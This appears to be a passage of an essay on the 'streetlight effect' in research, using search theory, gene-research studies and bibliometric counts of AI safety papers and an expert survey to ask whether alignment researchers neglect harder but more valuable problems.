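Hong's theorems assume that the searcher has derived *q* from physical laws or measured it in repeated tests. Even rescue teams often lack such measurements. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue*, a report on trials with volunteer searchers, presents the first sound and practical method for measuring detection probabilities on land, after nearly 30 years of argument among rescuers. Alignment researchers are worse off because they can't hide a solution to alignment and count how many searchers miss it, as rescue teams can with a dummy in the woods.

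A wrong *p* does less harm in a long search than in a short one. Hong distinguishes the chance of success given the searcher's beliefs from the chance given where the object really is. The plan that is best by the first measure need not be best by the second. If the key in the example is in the dark, the best plan for twelve looks finds it 40 per cent of the time, while spending all twelve looks in the dark would find it 46 per cent of the time. The plan is still not a mistake, because the searcher did not know where the key was. The only plan sure to be best by the second measure is to put all the effort where the object is, which requires already knowing its location. Hong also proves that the chance of success approaches certainty as the search gets longer, provided that the searcher gave the true place some probability and that enough effort there would find the object. A researcher who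 expects to have little time can't count on this, nor can one who rules a place out completely.

Researchers also disagree about *p*. A funder can either average their beliefs into one map and plan from that, or give each camp a share of the money to spend on its own plan. Judged by the averaged map, the single plan is always at least as good. In Hong's examples, splitting the money actually works better, in one case because a camp that was nearly certain happened to be right. That certainty would have hurt the search if the camp had been wrong.

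There may also be more than one key. *Look Under the Light Post* grants that alignment will probably need many people's partial solutions, that there may be no solution, and that people may already have the parts without knowing how to assemble them. The best way to search depends heavily on whether the man needs one key or all of them. Suppose there is certainly one key under the lamp and another in the dark, with the same *q* as before. If either key opens the door, he should spend all twelve looks under the lamp, and he is almost certain to succeed. If the door needs both keys, the best split is three looks under the lamp and nine in the dark, which succeeds about 32 per cent of the time, while staying under the lamp always fails. Some disputes about easy alignment work are probably about whether one key is enough. People who think that any one of several modest safeguards could prevent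 a catastrophe will see good reason to stay in the light, unlike those who think that one unsolved problem defeats them all.

The greedy rule stops being reliable when the hidden objects are connected. In a thesis on searching for one object whose location is correlated with another's, Bakambana (2025) had to calculate the optimum with dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of choices by solving many smaller problems. Bakambana used the greedy rule only as a baseline.

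A search can also be useful without finding anything. Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov (2026), in *Space Exploration*, model a searcher who knows that similar options have similar payoffs, so each option she tries teaches her about others like it. In their experiment, people mostly behaved as the model predicted and changed how they searched as the correlations changed. Research often works like this. An unsuccessful attempt to explain a small network may teach researchers something about larger ones, which would make it worth more than *p* × *q* / *c*. The same argument can favour searching in the dark. After hundreds of projects on similar small networks, the next one may teach very little, while a first serious attempt on an unexplored problem could change what people believe about related problems. In a 1979 passage quoted in *Searching in the Dark*, the economist Martin Weitzman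 thought it plausibly better, other things being equal, to open a box whose contents tell the searcher about other boxes. But it seemed difficult to him to turn this into a simple rule except in the most elementary cases.

Finding an answer is also of little use to someone who does not recognise it. The Coast Guard's guide distinguishes detecting an object from recognising it, and gives the example of an ice patrol whose radar picks up both ships and icebergs, which its operators have to tell apart by course and speed. Someone looking for keys will easily recognise them, but an alignment researcher may not be able to tell whether a training method that makes today's models behave well would help keep a much more capable system safe. A submarine also stays the same during a search, whereas the systems that alignment researchers are trying to make safe change from year to year, so an approach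 that was investigated properly in 2022 may need investigating again.

### Many searchers and too much light

*Look Under the Light Post* gives the most hopeful account of many people searching at once. Each person's skills and interests light a different area, and whoever finds the answer can tell the others. The essay therefore advises people to work on the alignment problems that suit them, as long as they believe those problems are relevant, and especially if others are neglecting them. One reader replied that applying Bible scholarship to research on world hunger would probably waste the scholar's time.

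The advice also depends on people having different lamps. If twelve people have the same training and take one look each, each may reason that a look under the lamp has a 10 per cent chance of success and a look in the dark only 4 per cent. All twelve then look under the lamp, which gives the group a 20 per cent chance of success, when dividing the looks between the two places could have given it 47 per cent. Even 20 per cent may be too high, because the formula treats the looks as independent. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, just as more ships listening for dead beacons would have heard nothing.

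The best way for one man to divide twelve looks among places is also best for twelve people with one look each, as long as they are equally skilled and tell each other when they find something. We can therefore define the streetlight effect exactly for a whole field, as effort spent in the light beyond the point where the next look would be worth more elsewhere. Hong states the general condition for divisible effort. Under the best plan, a little more effort is worth the same in every place that receives any, and places where even the first bit of effort is worth less receive none, so a problem may have nobody working on it without being neglected.

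For a field with twelve looks to spend, the effect begins at the third look under the lamp:

| Looks under the lamp | Looks in the dark | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

A mild streetlight effect does very little harm. A field that takes twice as many looks in the light as it should lowers its chance of success by about one percentage point, while one that looks only in the light loses more than half its chance. Never looking in the light is also a mistake, and in this example it is worse than dividing the looks evenly.

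In these figures, the key is equally valuable wherever it is found. Research problems differ in importance, so the value of a look also depends on how much risk a solution would remove. If a solution in the dark would remove three times as much risk as one under the lamp, the first look in the dark is worth 0.12, compared with 0.10 under the lamp, so the search should start in the dark. Much of the argument about alignment research concerns how much more risk a solution in the dark would remove. Critics of easy work put this number very high for the problems they think the field neglects.

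The definition depends on the value of the next look, but a field's track record mostly reflects earlier ones. Four looks under the lamp have an average value of 0.047, which is better than any look in the dark. But the fourth is worth only 0.0125, less than half as much as the ninth look in the dark that it displaces. A funder who compares the average success of past projects would therefore keep funding searches under the lamp.

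## Where has the effect been documented in other sciences?

Showing that a field has a streetlight effect requires knowing which problems its researchers neglect and roughly how important those problems are. Researchers in human genetics come closest to knowing both. They have had a list of the roughly 19,000 human protein-coding genes since the Human Genome Project was completed in 2003, and any of these genes might turn out to cause a disease or be a drug target.

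In 2011, Aled Edwards and colleagues argued in the *Nature* article *Too Many Roads Not Taken* that much research still went to genes that were already well known before the Human Genome Project ended. Later teams tested this claim by comparing how much attention each gene gets with some measure of its importance.

### Publications and evidence

In *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018) suspected a streetlight effect and called it that. They measured attention by counting the publications that linked a gene to a disease. They ranked genes' importance by how reliably their activity changed with each of 104 conditions, using gene-activity data from more than 41,000 patients. Such data cover thousands of genes at once, so a famous gene has no advantage over an obscure one.

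They compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between publications and evidence was −0.003, and it was 0.017 when they used inherited genetic variants instead of gene activity. Publications had a weak correlation of 0.110 with the number of functions already listed for a gene in the Gene Ontology, a standard database, and that correlation was very unlikely to be chance.

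The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence of a streetlight effect than they appear. Haynes and colleagues counted only gene-disease pairs with at least ten publications, and leaving out the low end of a range usually shrinks a correlation. They also accept that some genes, such as BRCA1 in breast cancer, deserve attention for reasons that activity data would not show. But Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, used a different collection of cancer data and also found no sign that a gene's publication count tracks any objective measure of its significance.

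Haynes and colleagues think the usual way of analysing experiments keeps little-studied genes from getting attention. Researchers take the interesting genes from an experiment, which may number several hundred, and run them through software that groups genes by their recorded functions and leaves out genes that have none. They then study some of the familiar genes and publish what they learn, which adds to those genes' recorded functions. Haynes and colleagues measured the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every gene has the same number of recorded functions and approaches 1 when a single gene has them all. It rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. They also simulated several patterns of growth, and the real figures best matched one that increasingly favoured genes that started with many recorded functions.

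### How much ease of study explains

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tested whether they could predict how much had been published on a gene without using any information about its role in disease. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, trained a statistical model on 12,948 genes, and tested it on genes left out of its training. The predicted ranking of genes by number of publications had a correlation of 0.64 with the real ranking. With only 15 of the features, the correlation was 0.61. These included the length of the gene, how much of its product cells make and in how many tissues, and how well its protein mixes with water. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily a gene can be studied with traditional methods.

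When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on the matching genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. Biologists often work out what a gene does in an animal first, so a human gene with a well-studied counterpart is easier to start studying.

These correlations probably overstate the effect of ease. One group of the 15 features describes how badly people and cells tolerate damage to a gene, which is also a sign of its importance. A mouse gene may be popular to study for the same good reasons as its human counterpart. But Stoeger and colleagues also compared popularity directly with two signs of importance. The most-studied genes received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied, but were only three to five times as likely to be genes that people can hardly live without, or to have turned up in genome-wide searches for links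 to human traits.

Funding followed a similar pattern. The model predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43.

Some of this is historical. The 16 per cent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27 per cent of genes had never had a full publication's worth of attention, but for 83 per cent of these, someone had already collected data that could guide an experiment. Lack of a starting point may explain why researchers neglected those genes in 1995, but it is a weaker explanation now.

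COVID-19 was a new disease that scientists could study with modern tools. Even so, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) reports that scientists had so far ignored human genes that genome-wide data linked to the infection, unless those genes were already popular research subjects before the pandemic. This was an early count, and the importance of any particular gene was not yet known.

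### Between the experiment and the paper

Neglected genes might be missing from the literature because experiments rarely identify them, because experimenters pass over them, or because later researchers don't follow them up. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) compared these explanations in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, using 909 studies that each examined thousands of genes. The studies searched people's DNA for variants linked to a trait, tested which proteins attach to one another, measured gene activity, or disabled genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to see what changed. Richardson and colleagues counted a gene as a hit if a study linked it to the study's subject, and treated a mention in the title or abstract as a sign of attention.

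| Method | Studies | Hit genes | Hits named in those studies' titles or abstracts | Hits named in later papers citing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA variants | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 319 |
| Protein attachment | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 407 |
| Gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 692 |
| CRISPR screens | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 19 |

Little-studied genes were lost mostly between the experiment and the paper. They were often hits, but authors mostly named hits that others had already studied heavily. This preference stayed the same or weakened slightly in later papers. The DNA searches are a partial exception, because their hits were already better known than most genes.

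The choice of which genes to name in an abstract is better evidence of neglect than the small numbers in the fourth column, which would be small anyway because an abstract has no room for thousands of names. Being a hit is also only weak evidence that a gene matters, since 18,295 genes, nearly all human genes, were hits in at least one activity study. The preference for famous genes remained when Richardson and colleagues counted only one randomly chosen gene per abstract.

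Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 factors that other scientists had suggested might influence the choice of genes, and 33 were associated with it for at least one method. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a laboratory could order a ready-made piece of DNA for working with the gene, and the most informative factor measured on a scale was the number of existing papers about the gene. The researchers suggest that the ready-made DNA may be a result of a gene's popularity as well as a cause, since laboratories tend to make materials for the genes they study.

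Since 2001, papers about less-studied genes have typically collected more citations, though authors might avoid these genes because they expect few. For large-scale experiments, Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a gene's obscurity and citations. Their comparison includes only finished papers, and a scientist who spends two years on an obscure gene and finds nothing may have none, like Alice in Wentworth's model. Stoeger and colleagues had warned that studying such genes might teach scientists little and put junior researchers' careers at risk.

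### When a middling find stops the search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a working paper by Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), shows how a field can miss its best option even when everyone in it is rational and all the data are accurate. In the paper's model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each kind is, but not which project is which. They take turns choosing in two rounds, and after the first round everyone learns what each chosen project was worth. Anyone can then switch to a project someone else explored and receive its full value.

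In their example, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15, so an unexplored project is worth 3.6 on average. If nobody knows anything at the start, everyone may as well try a different project. Each person expects 3.6 in the first round. The group has a 67 per cent chance of finding a project worth 15, and each person expects about 11 in the second round, for a total of 14.6.

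Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who explores instead of taking it gives up 2.4 on average in the first round for a 20 per cent chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second. That chance is worth only 1.8 on average, so everyone takes the 6 in both rounds and ends up with 12. The accurate information leaves each person 2.6 worse off and removes any chance of finding the best project.

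Her choice is bad for the group because her discovery would also be worth 1.8 to each of the other four. The information does no harm if people can coordinate. If four of them explored different projects while the fifth took the known one, the group could expect about 77 in total, compared with 73 when nobody has any information and 60 when everyone takes the safe project.

The effect occurs only with a fairly uncommon combination of payoffs. If excellent projects are common enough, people will look for them out of self-interest, and if they are extremely rare, the group is right to settle for the middling one. Competition also weakens the effect, because when only a few people can profit from a project, the others have to look elsewhere. This fits the finding by Carmon and colleagues that crowding gets much worse when everyone who succeeds receives full credit. Science may be quite close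 to that condition, since Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that the second paper to report a finding gets about 79 per cent as many citations as the first.

Researchers tested a model of the effect in December 2024 with 180 people, mostly students, recruited through a laboratory in Vienna. Participants in groups of five saw five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, and knew that the chances were 60, 20 and 20 per cent. In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed one gem before anyone chose.

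In the main version, 120 participants could share any mountain without loss. Groups that saw nothing in advance found a diamond whenever there was one to find. Groups that saw a ruby found a diamond only 45.5 per cent of the time. They explored 45 per cent of the unknown mountains, compared with 83 per cent for groups that saw nothing. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference.

The loss in money was much smaller than the loss in discoveries. Groups that saw a ruby earned 68 per cent of the maximum, while groups that saw nothing earned 73 per cent. The groups that saw a ruby did better in the first round and worse in the second, so anyone judging them halfway through would have thought the information had helped.

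The model predicts that nobody would explore after seeing a ruby, but some people did, especially those who were less averse to risk. When only three people could profit from each mountain, seeing a ruby still seemed to reduce discoveries by about 24 points, though the evidence was weaker. The effect disappeared when only one person could profit.

The game made the search easier for groups without information, because five players could cover five mountains in one round. No field has enough people to try every gene for every disease at once, so its chance of finding the best gene without guidance is much lower than a group's chance of finding the best mountain in the game.

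### The same test on diseases

Research on two rare diseases suggests that a similar effect occurs in medicine. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease and the gene APOA1. Researchers followed it up, but they did not identify the real cause, mutations in another gene, until 1999. By contrast, early work on Gardner syndrome produced only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

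To test whether this pattern is general, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. They called the top 10 per cent of links breakthroughs, the next 30 per cent middling and the rest low. They then compared diseases by the best gene scientists had found before 2000. Diseases with a middling gene were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than diseases with only low-scoring genes, and their breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. Researchers studying them also explored about a fifth fewer new genes per paper.

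The size of the effect depends on how the data are analysed. The 16-point gap in the paper's abstract and the 2.8-year delay in its introduction match a check limited to diseases with more than 25 publications. Among diseases with more than five publications, the gap is about 4 points and could be due to chance. It falls to about 2 points if the early period ends in 1995, or if only the top 5 per cent of links count as breakthroughs. The decline in exploration is more reliable because it appears in all of these versions.

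Diseases with a middling gene might also be harder to solve for other reasons. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a matching one, because experiments on mice are cheaper. For some diseases, more of the genes with a mouse match happen to be middling. Using only this source of variation, they estimated that a middling find lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by 15.9 years. These figures are hard to take at face value because the comparison group includes diseases that already had their breakthrough before 2000, so part of the gap was there from the start.

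The scores are a bigger problem. They rise with the number of publications about a link and the number of expert databases that list it, and those databases rarely include genes that nobody has studied. A gene may therefore count as a "breakthrough" partly because it has received a lot of attention. Hoelzemann and colleagues reply that higher scores are associated with more patents and approved drugs, and that the 2015 scores rank genes much as later scores do. But drug companies also read the literature, so patents and drugs may follow attention too.

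They recommend "floodlights", surveys that cover a whole field evenly, such as the Human Genome Project. Stoeger and colleagues concluded that, with rare exceptions, this project had not been enough to get scientists to explore new genes. The large experiments that Richardson and colleagues examined were also floodlights, and their authors mostly wrote about genes that were already well known.

### Questionnaires and students

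Psychologists have accused their own field of choosing convenient methods and subjects. In 2007, Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and David Funder complained that researchers in social and personality psychology had largely stopped observing behaviour and now relied on questionnaires. Asking a hundred people whether they would help a stranger takes an afternoon, while arranging for each to meet a stranger who needs help may take months. Hellrigel-Holderbaum makes much the same objection to safety tests that ask a language model what it would do.

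Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan made a related criticism in *Most People Are Not WEIRD* (2010). They argued that behavioural scientists drew conclusions about people in general from subjects who mostly came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and who were often the scientists' own students. The Viennese students who searched for diamonds are a sample of this kind.

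Psychologists have no list of every behaviour worth studying, so nobody can calculate how much observation would be enough. The complaint about narrow samples is easier to check, because researchers can repeat a study in another society and see whether the result changes. Henrich and his colleagues found that where such comparisons existed, people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies were often unusual.

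### An easy measurement that misled

Doctors made a different mistake with drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Extra beats are easy to count on a recording and some drugs suppress them, so doctors prescribed those drugs in the hope of saving lives. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to either the drug or a placebo. In 1989 the trial stopped testing two of the drugs early because more patients were dying on them than on the placebo.

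These doctors were working on the right problem, sudden death after a heart attack, but they trusted a stand-in that was easy to measure. Counting deaths corrected the mistake, and moving researchers to other problems would not have. Unlike a streetlight effect, which leaves a solution unfound, a bad stand-in makes people think they have found one. A field can have both faults, because a convenient measurement also attracts researchers to the problems where they can use it.

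### What the gene studies leave open

The gene studies were possible because scientists had a full list of candidates and some measures of importance that didn't depend on popularity, both of which alignment research lacks. Scientists needed the list to count the genes that researchers had ignored, and the measures to check whether the popular genes were popular because they mattered most.

Under the search rule, even a good measure of a gene's importance isn't enough to determine how much attention the gene should get. The thirteenfold attention that the most-studied genes receive could be reasonable if they are also far easier to study, or far too much if scientists have already learned most of what they can from them.

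Neglected genes may also be less important in ways that these measures miss. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) examined whether some genes active in the brain go unstudied because of researchers' social habits or because the genes have unusual biology. According to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026), understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, active in fewer tissues and under weaker evolutionary constraint. Weak constraint means that evolution has tolerated changes to the gene, which may mean that less depends on it. The same traits make a gene harder to study, partly because a young gene often has no counterpart in mice. Ease of study is therefore hard to separate from importance, even in the field with the best data.

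Research on some neglected genes has proved worthwhile. Haynes and colleagues had earlier linked a little-known gene, PTK7, to lung cancer, and a drug targeting it later showed acceptable safety in its first trial in patients, though the trial did not show that the drug works. Stoeger and colleagues describe C1orf106, a gene with the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, which nobody had followed up until recent experiments showed that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable. Richardson's team used an early version of their software for finding neglected genes to pick out *Sfpq*. This led them to propose that long genes become less active with age, which they then confirmed in several species. Two other groups published similar findings within about three months, so scientists would probably have learned this anyway.

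These are success stories, and two of them come from the critics' own laboratories. Nobody has counted the neglected genes that scientists studied without learning anything useful. Richardson and colleagues propose an experiment in which papers would name randomly chosen hits in their abstracts, to test whether a mention is enough to attract research. To learn whether that research is worthwhile, scientists would have to study a random sample of neglected genes and compare the results with the same amount of new work on popular ones.

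## Where does published safety research effort go?

Alignment researchers have no complete list of problems to compare published work against, but several teams have sorted large numbers of papers by topic. Although the teams disagree about what counts as safety research and which neglected topics matter, each found that most of the work is in a few areas.

### Ten conferences

The most detailed count comes from Silva and Oduro, who covered 2020 to 2025 and chose four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They expected that it would not, based on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats the well-off white man as though he stood for humanity. They also found few papers on catastrophic risk, which surprised them. They are therefore unlikely to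 have designed the study to produce that result, though it fits their criticism of the field.

A language model first sorted the 69,290 papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to keep doubtful papers as safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove papers included by mistake but could not recover excluded ones. This left 3,172 safety candidates. A variant of the model with longer instructions then judged whether safety was a main aim of each paper or a side note, and gave each paper one primary topic. This stage cut the number to 2,182.

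| Primary topic | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
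| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Model organisms | 3 | 0.1% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Six other topics | 78 | 3.6% |

The three largest topics make up 72 per cent of the papers. The third largest is alignment training, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Two papers are on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to get around the people using it.

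Silva and Oduro's figure of 28 papers on catastrophic risk depends on which topics are included. Scalable oversight, agent foundations and model organisms also concern systems that might mislead or outgrow the people in charge of them. Adding these brings the total to 181 papers, or about 8 per cent, which is six times the original figure but still well under half the number on red-teaming.

Silva and Oduro confirmed 34 safety papers from 2020, 160 from 2023, 580 from 2024 and 1,282 from 2025. Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 56 per cent of the yearly total to 33 per cent, while attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations together rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Agent foundations dropped from 18 per cent to under 1. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", but only its share fell, since the percentages work out at about six papers in 2020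 and eight in 2025.

Silva and Oduro connect the shift to the spread of chat models, which gave thousands of researchers systems they could attack and retrain. Their explanation is consistent with both the complaint that researchers study whatever is at hand and the more charitable view that they turned to chatbots because the public had started using them.

Nearly all the safety papers (93.8 per cent) used automated metrics, which are scores a computer can calculate without a person judging each case. Only 1.1 per cent drew on studies of people, 0.8 per cent on deployed systems and 0.4 per cent on audits. Ethics papers used automated metrics less often (68.5 per cent) and deployed systems and audits more often (about 5 per cent each). Automated scores take little time or money to produce, so a field that prefers easy work would be likely to use them. But they are poor evidence that the work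 in any single paper was easy, since a difficult test for deception can also be scored automatically.

### How much depends on the definitions

Silva and Oduro's classifiers used only titles and abstracts and assigned each paper one primary topic. A paper about finding signs of lying inside a network could be classified as interpretability, so the count of 14 papers on scheming and deception probably understates the amount of relevant work.

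The least reliable step was deciding whether safety was a main aim. When Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on a sample, it agreed with the first on 85 per cent of papers. But most candidates passed this filter, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's κ, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models achieved, was 0.46. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 72 per cent agreement. Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when one answer dominates, was 0.79. One of the researchers also reviewed the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about this step, and agreed with the first model on 29.

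The models agreed better on topics, with a κ of 0.83, but that check covered only seven broad groups, not the 19 topics within them that the figures for control and biorisk depend on. If the model had put a dozen catastrophic-risk papers under other topics, the correct total would be 40 instead of 28, though the share would rise only from 1.3 to 1.8 per cent.

The count's omissions are a bigger problem. Silva and Oduro excluded journals, workshops, preprints, industry reports and the special conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well submit new tests for dangerous capabilities. The count also misses forum posts, where alignment researchers do much of their arguing and some of their publishing.

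The definition of safety matters even more. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used a broader one that includes robustness, uncertainty and explanation for AI systems of all kinds. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of that study's safety papers in their own collection, which covers much the same proceedings. Their first-stage model put only 27 per cent of these under safety, with 31 per cent under reliability and 32 per cent under general machine learning. The broader definition would make the share on neglected topics such as control and scheming even smaller, because it mostly adds work on the reliability of narrower systems.

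Estimates of safety's share of AI research depend on what counts as safety. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences for keywords, and found over 2,000 safety papers among some 18,000 published in 2025, or about 12 per cent. Silva and Oduro's figure for that year is 6.4 per cent. The keyword search included discrimination and misinformation, which Silva and Oduro mostly place under ethics or reliability.

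Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers from 2025 on threats to cognitive and mental health. Only two were on addiction, and none were on deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that describe a subject in other words, but even if theirs had missed four papers for each one it caught, the true number would be only 50, or about 0.3 per cent of the year's papers.

### Preprints and company research

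Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because nobody has reviewed them and because many later become conference papers, so including them would count the same work twice. These are sound reasons, but the exclusion could distort the picture of safety research in particular, because the newest safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They assembled 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025 by adding papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to a peer-reviewed collection.

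The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected deal mainly with the technical behaviour of models, especially adversarial attacks, robustness and learning by trial and error. They also cover topics that rarely appear in counts of conference papers, such as AI systems that collude, outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signals, and models that give a false account of their reasoning. The collection shows that such work exists, but it is a weak guide to how much there is, because the two researchers chose which laboratories and people to add. A hand-picked collection is better suited to their purpose, which was to compare safety with ethics.

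*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, including preprints and work on the companies' websites. It classifies 31 as work on improving the human feedback that developers use in training, 19 as mechanistic interpretability, 10 as robustness and 9 as safety evaluations. One paper was on model organisms, and none were on control or on safety when several AI systems interact.

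Company research was also concentrated, with 62 per cent of the papers on the two most popular topics, but its mix of topics differed from that of the conferences. Delaney and colleagues defined safety evaluations as tests for dangerous capabilities, which makes their nine papers roughly comparable with the 11 that Silva and Oduro found. Three companies had published nearly as many of these papers in two and a half years as ten conferences accepted in six years, so conference proceedings are a poor guide to the amount of work, at least on this topic.

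Companies also do safety research that they don't publish. Delaney and colleagues suggest this is because the results may help competitors or foreign governments, or because a company may not think a formal paper is worth the trouble. They add that interpretability is fairly harmless to publish, while details of some defences could help attackers. Counting papers therefore has its own streetlight effect, and may make interpretability look more dominant than it is inside the companies.

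Delaney and colleagues tried to correct for this by considering what each company stood to gain in reputation, regulatory compliance or product usefulness. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design" (building intrinsically safe systems) to remain neglected. Their report describes mid-2024, and companies' priorities may have changed since.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research at five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 as safety or reliability research. Their main database includes most preprints, and they added papers from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each with its share.

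Strauss and colleagues distinguished pre-deployment research, which examines a model before release, usually in a laboratory, from deployment research, which looks at what happens once people are using it. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both largely pre-deployment work. They estimated that even among papers on testing, only 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with systems in use.

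They also searched for eight areas that they considered high-risk in deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Matching papers made up 4 per cent of all generative AI papers from companies and 6 per cent of those from universities, but many were not safety research. Only 26 per cent of the medical matches were. The word lists were also narrow. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, health insurance or clinicians, so the search could easily miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The true shares are probably higher, but these areas would be prominent only if the error were very large.

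Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. If that philosophy guided company research, one might expect many papers on scheming and loss of control, but Silva and Oduro found very few at conferences. Part of the conflict comes from how Strauss and colleagues categorise papers. They count work on deception and power-seeking as alignment, along with work on making models helpful, such as getting a chatbot to follow instructions. They may be right about the motives of people at the companies, but these totals are not enough to establish that.

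### What experts would fund

Published safety research is concentrated under every definition. The allocation could still be right, because the next interpretability project could be worth more than the next one on control. Paper counts are also an uneven measure of effort, since one paper may take a student a few weeks and another may take a large team a year. To test the streetlight claim with these counts, someone would have to pair them with estimates of what the next project on each topic is worth.

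The closest thing to such estimates comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics, picked example papers for each, and invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of those papers, to rate the topics. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded. About half of those who described their backgrounds were academics, and 84 per cent gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise.

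Respondents chose the broad areas they knew and rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving a topic's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's two average ratings to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings on each question.

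This resembles the rule from search theory, with the cost fixed at $10 million, and the tractability question is rightly about extra money. But the ratings are not probabilities, so the order of the topics is more informative than the gaps between their scores. A topic that everyone considers hopeless still scores 1 for tractability, a fifth of the maximum, so tractability scores can differ at most fivefold between topics whose real prospects might differ a hundredfold.

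The top topic was forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, followed by tests for deception and scheming, and then monitoring of AI agents. Some of the ratings can be compared with the conference counts, although the categories match only loosely.

| Topic in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 | Raters | Conference papers on the nearest topic |
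|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 2 | 3 | 11 (dangerous-capability evaluations) |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 | 4 | 14 (scheming and deception) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 | 7–8 | 761 (all interpretability) |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 | 4 | 2 (control) |
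| Model organisms | 4.07 | 3.86 | 22 | 14 | 3 (model organisms) |
| Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 | 4 | 422 (red-teaming) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 | 6–7 | 761 (all interpretability) |
| Training on feedback from AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 | 10 | 398 (alignment training) |

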